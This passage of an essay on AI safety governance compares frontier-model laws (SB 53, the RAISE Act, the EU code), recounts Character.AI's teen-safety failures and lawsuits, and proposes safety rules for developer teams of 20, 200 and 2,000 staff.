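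OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described "defense in depth", with sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

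On paper, this addresses much of Robinson's point about layers, but less of his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Engineers can add a monitor in a month, but the slow planning he admired in nuclear plants would mean fewer launches. The comparison is also partly unfair to OpenAI, because nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave, and nobody can yet do this for a large model. Some trial and error is therefore unavoidable, though the company could run the trials where errors do less harm.

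### Which small developers the law covers

A developer that stays small may never face the pressures that led Anthropic and OpenAI to write their rules. Legislators have mostly chosen not to regulate small developers, and they measure size by computing power and revenue instead of number of employees.

| Law or code | Computing operations used in training | Company size | Main duties above the thresholds |
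| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | No minimum, but simpler compliance for small firms | Assess and reduce severe risks, often with outside evaluators |

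The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the revenue figure and the deadline for New York. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it is the standard way to show compliance with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. At the prices used earlier for SB 53, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a twenty-person start-up could raise. The European threshold can therefore apply to much smaller companies than the American thresholds do.

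The American revenue test leaves a gap for well-funded laboratories that sell little or nothing. A company with fifty staff and a billion dollars from investors could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework in California. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish some information when it released a new model. But SB 53's fines apply only to the larger companies. A laboratory that plans no release, as Safe Superintelligence originally did, also has nothing to publish at that stage, so the public depends almost entirely on its founders' word.

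The law relies a good deal on trust at large companies too, because they write their own frameworks. California can penalize a company for breaking its framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

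The thresholds are reasonable because they are aimed at catastrophes that only the most powerful models could cause. A twenty-person firm that builds a recipe assistant on someone else's model would gain little from writing a framework about biological weapons, and the work could take a noticeable share of its time. But the thresholds were never meant to cover ordinary harm from a popular product, which a small company can cause on a large scale.

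### Character.AI

Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, had about 130 employees in the summer of 2024 and roughly 20 million monthly users, or more than 150,000 users per employee. Many users were teenagers, and some came to treat the characters as close friends or partners.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI character. His mother sued in October, and the same day the company announced new protections, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line, changes to the model for minors and a reminder after an hour of use. In December, after another lawsuit, it described a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. It did not stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025,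 21 months after Setzer's death.

The order of events is consistent with outside pressure having produced the protections, but doesn't prove it. The company said in October 2024 that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the previous six months, so some work had probably begun before the lawsuit. It settled the Setzer case and several others in January 2026, and no court decided whether its product had caused the death. Still, the risk was easy to foresee in a product designed for emotional conversation, and a warning message takes little work to add. A much smaller team could have written a one-page rule for handling talk of self-harm.

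None of the frontier-model thresholds would have prompted such a rule. Since January 2026, however, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbot operators of any size to have a protocol for suicidal users. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, so the company's case does not support the idea that a start-up can safely delay protections until it has grown.

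### Rules for teams of 20, 200 and 2,000

Character.AI's history suggests that developers should choose rules by the harm a product could do as well as by headcount. The table assumes that the developer's models could cause serious harm and that larger teams keep the smaller teams' rules. A team of 20 that runs thousands of AI agents should also consider the monitoring in the last row. J marks a judgement, either a guessed cost or an untested benefit.

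| Staff | Rule | Cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | One page naming who approves a release, which tests come first and what result stops it | A day to write and an hour per release (J) | Sine and colleagues found better business results in young firms with clearer roles; the benefit for safety is J |
| 20 | A second person repeats any test that decides a release | About a day per release (J) | The arithmetic of independent checks; whether close colleagues are independent enough is J |
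| 20 | No contract stops staff from criticizing safety | An hour of a lawyer's time (J) | OpenAI's exit agreements show the danger; the benefit in so small a firm is J |
| 200 | A named officer can delay a release, and has a deputy | One or two salaries, up to 1% of staff | Anthropic's account of its own policy; whether the post works without a co-founder in it is J |
| 200 | A signed log records every safety check and exemption | An hour or two a week (J) | Helen Toner used such records to correct what OpenAI's board had heard |
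| 200 | Staff can report concerns by two routes, one of them to a director | A few days to set up (J) | Interviews show that employees often stay silent; whether a new route changes this is J |
| 2,000 | The company publishes thresholds and regular risk reports | Several full-time staff (J) | Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's jailbreak defences; the effect of the newer reports is J |
| 2,000 | Outside reviewers comment before the company decides | About 30 days per report, on Anthropic's timetable | No published results yet; the benefit is J |
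| 2,000 | Software monitors AI agents and alerts a person quickly | About 20% of the computing power it watches, by OpenAI's estimate in Liu | Anthropic found some incidents months late; whether faster alerts would have prevented harm is J |
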